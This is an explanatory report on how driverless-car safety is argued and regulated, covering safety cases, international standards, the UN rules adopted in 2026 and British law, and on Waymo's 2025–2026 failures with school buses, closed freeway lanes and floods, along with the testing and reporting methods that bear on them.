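Even after a sensible mix of proofs, simulations and track tests, a developer still has to persuade someone that the results justify putting the car on the road. Developers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), a regulator should receive a definition of the vehicle and its operation, an analysis of its hazards, test results, and evidence of how the company manages safety. The report also calls for an argument that all this is complete enough to support the company's claims, and test reports alone usually don't include one.

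### A safety case for the crossing

Suppose the car from the earlier examples now limits itself to 40 km/h in rain. The developer's top claim is that the car, driving on certain streets in daylight at no more than 50 km/h, poses no unreasonable risk to people using the crossing. No test addresses that claim directly, so the developer divides it into smaller ones.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Assumption | Reason for doubt |
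|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is complete enough | Crash records, expert review, road driving | These streets resemble those in the records | Nobody thought of a child on a scooter |
| The car detects people at least 25 metres away | Labelled images, simulation, track tests with dummies | The dummies and images resemble the people who cross | Low sun, wheelchairs |
| Once it detects someone, the software brakes in time | Proof about the control software | Estimates of speed and distance stay within stated limits | The model may omit a delay |
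| The brakes slow the car by 7 m/s² on dry roads and 4 in rain | Brake tests, inspection records | The tyres have enough tread | Wet leaves |
| If a sensor or brake fails, the car stops somewhere safe | Proof of the switching rule, tests with deliberate faults | The monitor notices the failure | The monitor uses the same camera |
| The evidence still holds after release | Field data, control of updates | Operators report what happens | A change that nobody notices |

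Simple arithmetic connects the three middle claims about detection, software and brakes. At 40 km/h in rain, the car needs 21 metres to stop, so detection at 25 metres leaves 4 metres to spare, which satisfies the ten-foot rule. The claim about the hazard list rests mostly on judgement. The step from the six sub-claims to the top claim does too, because someone has to decide that six are enough and that the remaining risk is reasonable.

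Writing the argument down shows where it is weak. Suppose the track team stages 300 crossings and the car never detects the dummy late. By the zero-failure bound, this supports a claim that the late-detection rate is below 1%. If people step out in front of the car 20 times a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean about 73 late detections a year. The developer needs either much more evidence or a further sub-claim with its own evidence, for example that late detection rarely ends in a collision because pedestrians usually stop too.

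Small doubts also add up. A developer who is 95% sure of each of six sub-claims can be only about 74% sure that all six are true, if the doubts are unrelated. If the doubts are related, the figure could be anywhere from 70% to 95%.

### What the standards require

Certification is an independent body's decision that a system complies with the regulations. Fisher and colleagues stress that this is a legal rather than scientific assessment. Standards describe how developers can show compliance. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues found that most standards gave little guidance on autonomy or uncertainty. Newer standards have since filled part of this gap for driverless cars.

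ISO 26262, the main international standard for the electronics in road vehicles, deals with faults. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. Together, the ratings set a level from A to D, with D the strictest. Losing the brakes in city traffic would be rated D, because it could kill someone, cars brake constantly, and a driverless car has nobody on board to take over. For such a hazard, the standard's target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. It has no equivalent figure for software, which doesn't wear out and fails only because of mistakes already in it. Developers must instead combine reviews, analysis and several kinds of test. They must also write a safety case. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving*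 (2024), from the British industry consortium MISRA, offers a structure of claims for one.

A car that fails to recognise a wheelchair user may have no fault in this sense. Every part works as designed, but the design isn't good enough. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these hazards. It requires developers to reduce the hazardous scenarios they know about and look for ones they don't. They can recreate a known scenario, such as low sun behind a pedestrian, in a simulator or on a track. Simon Burton, in the University of York article, concludes that some vehicle tests will always be necessary because simulation and analysis are less suited to finding unknown scenarios. He sees a place for formal verification in narrow components, such as the part that plans the car's behaviour. Developers following ISO 21448 therefore cannot rely on one kind of evidence.

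UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, is a standard for assessing the safety case. It sets no required test mileage or pass mark. It lists many topics, and the developer must address each required topic or justify leaving it out. An assessor then checks the argument. Because the developer did not write the lists, they help prevent omissions, but a company could work through every item and still make a poor argument for safety.

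The University of York's 2022 SACE guidance provides templates for the safety argument in eight stages. The early stages define where the machine will work and which scenarios are hazardous there. A later stage covers what happens when the machine leaves its defined operating conditions, for example when snow starts to fall on a car designed for dry and wet roads. Verification is the last stage, so engineers should know which claim a test supports before they run it.

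This flexibility is deliberate. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), prepared with York and others for Britain's transport department, advised against a prescriptive test for low-speed automated vehicles because the technology was changing quickly and no standard method existed. The drawback is that two competent assessors could read the same safety case and disagree.

### Waymo's criteria for release

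Waymo's *A blueprint for AV safety* (2023) makes the absence of unreasonable risk its top claim and sorts hazards into architectural, behavioural and operational ones. A failed sensor would be an architectural hazard, for instance, and a turn across a cyclist's path would be a behavioural one. Operational hazards arise while the service is running.

For behavioural hazards, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, set out five dimensions for choosing acceptance criteria:

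- how severe the harm could be
- what role the car played in the conflict
- which driving ability is involved
- whether the system is working fully or in a degraded state
- whether the criterion concerns single events or totals

The dimensions help Waymo check whether its criteria leave something out. For example, a company that counted only the crashes its own car started would learn nothing about how well the car avoids crashes when other people make mistakes.

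Waymo now uses twelve criteria to approve a release because, it says, no single metric or method can evaluate safety alone (statement reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy*, 2025). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains one criterion in detail. Waymo compares its software in dangerous scenarios with a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the road. The software has to do at least as well as the model within each group of scenarios and each group of road users.

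Grouping matters because a good average can hide a bad result. Suppose a test has 900 scenarios with cars and 100 with cyclists. The software avoids 95% of the collisions with cars and 60% of those with cyclists, while the model driver avoids 90% and 80%. The software avoids more collisions in total, 915 to 890, but it fails under Waymo's rule because it does worse than the model driver with cyclists.

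According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo treats its acceptance criteria as predictions until the cars are in service. The fleet's low injury rate suggests that the predictions have mostly been sound, but it cannot show which of the twelve criteria were responsible. Outsiders can study the structure of Waymo's safety case and several of its methods, but the company has not published the complete case for any release. Its competitors do not have to follow the same approach. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready.

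### The United Nations method

Governments have come closer to a consensus. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations developed a "multi-pillar" method for assessing automated driving that combines a catalogue of scenarios with five kinds of check.

| Part of the method | At the crossing | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario catalogue | Ways in which people cross, with ranges of speed, timing, light and weather | Omits what nobody listed |
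| Simulation | Thousands of variations on those scenarios | The simulator may not match the street |
| Track tests | A few of the scenarios, with a real car and a dummy | Few runs, staged conditions |
| Road tests | Ordinary driving over the real crossing | Rare dangers seldom appear |
| Audit | Inspection of the company's hazard analysis and safety management | A good process can still produce a bad car |
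| In-service monitoring | Reports of collisions and other safety problems after release | Some lessons come too late for the people involved |

Simulations and track tests can both miss whatever the catalogue omits, whereas road tests and monitoring depend on it less. During the method's development, a Chinese expert asked how anyone could ensure that the combined pillars were sufficient, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation. The Canadian co-chair pointed to a chapter on applying them. That chapter gives guidance on procedure, but it cannot supply the missing figure for how often the pillars miss the same fault.

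A manufacturer who wants simulation results to count as evidence has to show that the simulator is credible. The UN guidelines behind the rules cover what the tool can represent, how accurately it reproduces real measurements, whether its data and algorithms are correct, what skills its users need, and whether it suits its purpose. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment from June 2026 that makes manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For the crossing, the manufacturer might state that the simulator covers wet roads up to 50 km/h but does not reproduce glare. The authority would then know to ask for other evidence about low sun. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, explains that the authority can also require demonstrations, audits or more tests.

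How closely simulation must match reality is still an open question. GlobalAutoRegs reports that participants at a workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones in other UN vehicle rules had not yet settled credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins. At GoMentum Station, even cases that were comfortably safe in simulation had too little margin to guarantee a safe run on the track.

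### The rules adopted in 2026

In June 2026, the forum adopted two sets of rules on automated driving because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Neither was yet law in every country. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected entry into force in about a month, but the United Nations' (2026) formal notice for Regulation 185, issued on 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. The US road safety regulator's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026) explains that each country is expected to start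 its own process for adopting the Global Technical Regulation. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own rules, though it may still influence American regulators.

Both sets of rules require a safety management system, credible testing, a safety case, monitoring after release and a safety data recorder. The performance requirements are general and set no maximum crash rate. In the draft that Sidley quotes, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system should aim to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group, quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

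Much therefore depends on how authorities interpret a safety case. The UN forum is still drafting guidance on this, and safety-case provisions are on the agenda for a new working group in December 2026. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning and warns against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology. China's mandatory national standard, published on 30 July 2026, builds on the UN draft and adds more specific provisions. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

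### Great Britain's second approval

In Great Britain, a driverless car would need to do more than meet the UN regulation before going on the road. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, it first needs type approval, which will include the UN requirements. The government must then decide that the car can drive itself safely and legally before authorising it. After release, a regulator can monitor safety data and enforce the rules, and independent investigators can examine incidents. The transport secretary must assess the whole fleet's performance every year.

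The Act sets two aims for the principles that guide authorisation. Cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and their use should make the roads safer overall. A car can meet the second aim without meeting the first. Suppose careful people drive 90% of all miles and have one injury crash per million miles, while everyone else has ten. The average is 1.9. A driverless car with a rate of 1.5 would make the roads safer if it replaced a typical mix of drivers, but it would be less safe than the careful ones. Waymo's published comparisons are mostly with the average.

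The UN regulation uses nearly the same phrase, requiring safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the British principles, proposes matching that standard rather than exceeding it, arguing that nobody has defined a higher one and that extra requirements would delay the benefits. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Members of the public found the phrase somewhat ambiguous and tended to explain it in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than crash statistics. An assessor could watch for those behaviours at the crossing.

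The choice of benchmark also depends on where the car drives. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles tie the comparison with human drivers to the system's operational design domain, while an older UN regulation, No. 157, does not. Without that link, a manufacturer could compare a car that drives only on motorways with people who drive on all kinds of roads.

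### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case should have revealed the danger of leaking fuel reaching a very hot air pipe. According to his review, the people preparing the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years. BAE Systems, which did most of the work, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave proposed calling such documents "risk cases" to change what their writers look for.

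Nancy Leveson argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She wanted engineers to search instead for ways the system could cause an accident. She also pointed out that hardly anyone had tested whether safety cases work better than other forms of regulation. Such a comparison is difficult because serious accidents are rare and nobody builds the same aircraft under two different sets of rules.

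Her criticism applies to the crossing example too. A developer under pressure to launch could fill the column of doubts with problems it has already solved.

One response, proposed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, is to build the argument by listing reasons why each step might fail and then trying to eliminate them. The doubts can concern the claim itself (the car has missed a wheelchair user), the evidence (the camera was cleaner in testing than it will be in service) or the inference (a car that detects dummies may not detect people). This method includes much of Leveson's approach, but it still relies on someone thinking of each doubt, and a team whose bonus depends on the launch date may be less likely to do so.

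Outside assessors have less reason than the developer to want a system to pass. UL 4600 requires independent assessment, and the UN rules let authorities inspect the company. But the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to check the work properly. Independent assessment helps only if the assessor has the time and skill to check the work and is willing to reject it.

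UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to check particular claims in the safety case. Suppose the developer claims that the car detects someone late in at most one crossing in 10,000. If the fleet then records five late detections in its first 10,000 crossings, the developer has to revise the argument even though nobody has been hurt, because the chance of five or more would be only about 0.4% if the claim were true. *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, a British framework from TRL, proposes that manufacturers specify in the safety case what they need to monitor to check its arguments. They need to choose the source of the data carefully, because the car's own count of late detections will omit any pedestrian it never detects. Somebody has to look for those cases in video recordings or in reports from the street.

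## Failures after approval and changes after testing

Waymo approves each software release against its twelve criteria and has a California permit to carry passengers without a driver. Yet between August 2025 and November 2026, its taxis drove past stopped school buses, into flooded streets and into closed freeway lanes. Most of the well-documented recent failures involve Waymo, but this is a poor guide to how it compares with its rivals, because it runs far more driverless taxis than any other American company and must explain every recall in writing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

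### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out its stop arm. Waymo's cars were designed to do this, but they also had a feature that moved them out of the way when they seemed to be blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo described the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

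According to Waymo, the older feature had never caused this behaviour before the release, so any evidence that it was safe came from cars that made different predictions. The assumption that nothing relevant had changed since the check was false.

Waymo later traced the first known event to 22 September, about a week after it deployed the release widely. Its engineers found the cause in October, validated a fix and sent it to all 3,067 driverless cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo believed its cars then handled stopped school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

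The violations continued. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district counted 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the correction. But CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more between the update and 23 January, or about 0.4 a week. The correction probably helped, although the winter holiday must explain part of the drop in the rate.

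The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that in November 2026 NHTSA began to review whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it was examining had happened afterwards. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported a total of 24 incidents in Austin by mid-January, and at least 14 of those came before 5 November. NHTSA must therefore have included later incidents or other cities. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If so, its later changes may have worked where the first did not, though schools were closed for part of that time.

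One of the later violations had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software correction could not have prevented the agent's mistake. A safety argument for such a car has to cover the people who advise it, including how often they misread a video image and what the car does when their answer conflicts with its sensors.

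Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. Waymo says its cars do better than people around school buses, and notes that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year. But human drivers also encounter far more school buses, and without the number of encounters for each group, we cannot tell from the two counts which is more likely to break the law.

Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket can change one person's behaviour within a day, but Waymo's cars repeat a mistake until engineers find its cause and change the software. Meanwhile, the fault can appear in several cities, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by late January. But a good correction can reach every car in less than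 two weeks.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Waymo's published injury comparisons exclude freeways, so its good record on city streets was little help in judging the new service. A car that cannot reliably interpret some cones can slow to walking pace on a city street, but slowing that much on a freeway may cause a crash.

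In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

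These causes need different tests. If the car does not recognise the zone, the assumption about its perception is wrong, and engineers can look for the fault with images of cones and signs. If the car recognises the zone but enters it to avoid something else, its designers ranked the hazards wrongly. Better perception would not correct that error, and a proof that the car followed its ranking would succeed without revealing it.

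On 16 June, Waymo began installing software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June. By November, the cars were entering closed lanes again. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on a site for car enthusiasts, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, citing Waymo's next recall filing.

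On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the latest incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also stopped its freeway service in other states. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall on 19 November, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported.

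The 11 incidents amount to nearly two a week, but the count starts 14 weeks after freeway driving resumed. At that rate, 14 weeks without an incident would be extremely unlikely. Either the count leaves out earlier incidents or something changed in the autumn, such as the software, the amount of roadwork or the number of freeway trips. The published accounts do not show which, and engineers need to know because a correction that never worked requires a different response from one that worked until conditions changed.

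Waymo stresses that these incidents caused no injuries or collisions. By the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound, 11 incidents without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to 24% each time a car enters a closed lane. Even that figure depends on the incidents being independent, but three of the cars entered the same closure near Burlingame. The DMV was right not to wait for a collision.

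### Floods, hand signals and dark traffic lights

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The car would have passed a test of whether it could detect flood water. But the requirements did not capture the harm, because on faster roads the software could treat slowing down as enough when the car needed to stop.

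NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the recall covers systems produced since March 2022. The weakness may therefore have gone unnoticed for four years and well over 100 million miles, most of them on dry roads. Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. This was a quick way to reduce the risk, but it depends on knowing where water will collect. CBS News reports that in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, so the first restrictions had probably missed some of those streets.

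In another failure, on 8 May 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped at a junction when one of the police officers directing traffic by hand signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer. According to AutoSpies, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The car should have stayed stopped until the officer released it, a requirement that temporal logic can express, but it seems to have treated the signal as expired once the officer was out of sight. A test that checked only whether the car stopped on command would have missed this. Waymo finished correcting the software on 6 November.

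When the December 2025 power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights, many Waymo taxis froze at once and blocked other vehicles, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a less reliable account from the news aggregator Head Topics, adds that workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. A single taxi that stops at a dark traffic light causes a small delay, but the argument that stopping is safe no longer holds when dozens of taxis do it in the same part of a city.

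Remote assistance can become overloaded for the same reason. Suppose a city has 800 driverless cars, each car requests help once an hour, and an agent needs 30 seconds to answer each request. Seven agents can just handle the average load. If every dark junction triggers a request and each car makes 40 requests an hour, the company needs 267 agents. A trial on a normal day would not reveal the shortage.

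A fallback manoeuvre can also cause injury. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, then dragged her along the road while pulling over. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but not when someone is under the car. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, Cruise has since lost its permits to deploy driverless cars and to test them without a human operator.

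### How evidence ages

Test evidence can lose value even if nobody changes the software. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo operates in 15 cities. Each new city may have its own signs, lane markings, weather and driving habits. Roads change in familiar cities too. A freeway lane that was open at noon may be full of workers by ten at night, so an afternoon test is no longer evidence that the lane is safe to enter.

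People also adapt to the cars. According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), Atlanta's school district has urged bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a stop. If the drivers then make children wait until the car has gone, the danger falls without any improvement in the software. It could rise again if a new bus driver has not heard the advice. Human driving, the benchmark for these cars, can change too. Waymo congratulated Austin's district on reducing violations by human drivers, so last year's figures may no longer be a fair measure of how people drive this year.

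A change to a system affects some earlier test results and not others. A new camera undermines tests of pedestrian detection but not of braking, while new tyres do the reverse. Engineers can list what each result depends on and repeat the test when something on the list changes. For Waymo's feature that moved cars out of the way, the list should have included the method of predicting other vehicles' behaviour. The new release would then have prompted a fresh test with school buses. This approach only works if someone has already noticed the dependency.

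### Regression testing

Regression testing checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. For a driverless car, a typical cycle has five steps:

1. Engineers keep a library of scenes, each with a rule for deciding whether the car passed.
2. They run the new software through the whole library, usually in simulation.
3. They compare each result with that of the previous version.
4. They investigate every new failure, and decide whether to correct the software or the test.
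5. When a fault appears on the road, they add a scene that reproduces it.

This is a good way to stop an old fault from returning, but it can miss a fault that needs an unfamiliar combination of events. The rule for passing matters as much as the scene. In the school-bus case, the car first slowed or stopped as it should, so a test that ended there would have passed it. To catch the fault, the simulation had to continue until the bus withdrew its stop arm.

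Engineers can also miss faults that appear only occasionally. Suppose the library contains 50 scenes with a school bus, and the new software drives off too early in one encounter out of 200. If the engineers run each scene once, they have only a 22% chance of seeing the fault. For a 95% chance, they need about 600 runs, and those runs have to vary in the ways that trigger the fault.

### Staged release

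In a staged release, a company installs new software on a few cars before the rest. The company might start on a closed course, then put specialists behind the wheel, and then use a small part of the driverless fleet. At each stage, engineers compare the new version's record with the old one's. They expand the release if the results are acceptable and restore the old version if they aren't. This limits how many people a bad update can affect and, unlike simulation, tests the software on real streets.

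The main drawback of trying a release on a few cars first is that they may not drive enough to encounter a rare fault. Waymo linked 12 citations to the school-bus fault between 25 September and 14 November, or about 1.7 a week for the whole fleet. If it had first tried the release on 5% of its cars for three weeks, the expected number of citations would have been about 0.25, with a 78% chance of none. Citations don't capture every event, and closer monitoring would have improved the odds of detecting the fault. But a trial in July, when schools are closed, could have run all month without exposing it.

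Engineers can improve a trial by choosing where and when the cars drive. To test a change to how the cars predict other vehicles' movements, they could send some of the first cars that receive it along school bus routes at eight in the morning, but they still have to guess which situations the change might affect. The stages of the trial also need to be further apart if the harm takes time to appear, and a company rushing to open new cities has a reason to shorten the interval.

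### Incident reporting

After release, companies and regulators depend on people or machines to detect problems. The operator has to recognise an event, decide whether the rules require a report, and send one if they do. The regulator then looks for a pattern, may open an investigation, and may later check whether the remedy worked.

A collision is easy to recognise, and this process began quickly after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to NHTSA's summary of its investigation, Waymo told the regulator the same day and provided the required report five days later.

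A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone is easier to overlook. Waymo's own monitoring detected a rise in these events in October 2025, but NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the reason for the agency's investigation. Austin's bus drivers had not alerted the school district's police. The district found the violations only when it reviewed footage from its bus cameras after a case in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. A city without such cameras might have recorded no violations. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, new rules in California require broader data reporting and set standards for remote staff, which should help with both weaknesses in the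 school-bus case.

Reports can also arrive long after the danger has passed. Waymo decided to recall the school-bus software on 2 December 2025, two weeks after it had updated every car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo submitted in May, covered software older than a release from the previous November. The number of recalls in a month is therefore a poor measure of the danger on the road at the time. A company that files promptly and describes its faults in detail may also look worse than one that does neither.

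### Comparing the failures with human driving

The number of incidents also grows with the fleet. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, yet the company's crash rate per million miles is falling. If mileage quadruples while accidents triple, the accident rate per mile falls by 25%, even though residents see more accidents.

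The failures with buses and closed lanes show that passing the checks did not guarantee safety. The checks may still have been useful, because nobody knows how many faults Waymo found and corrected before release. The failures are also consistent with the company's low overall injury rate, because an average over millions of ordinary miles can hide a fault that appears only beside school buses or roadworks. Regulators therefore need to assess safety in those places separately.

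The Santa Monica collision is harder to judge. The girl got out of a car in a queue and ran between vehicles into the road, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Waymo says its car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and she had only minor injuries. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

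This is a reasonable argument that the car braked well, although the model is Waymo's own. But the model appears to give the human driver the same approach speed, and a careful person who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars might have slowed down earlier. A slightly slower car, approaching at just under 16 mph, would have stopped before reaching her if it had braked as hard over the same distance. NHTSA is therefore also investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools at the start and end of the day.
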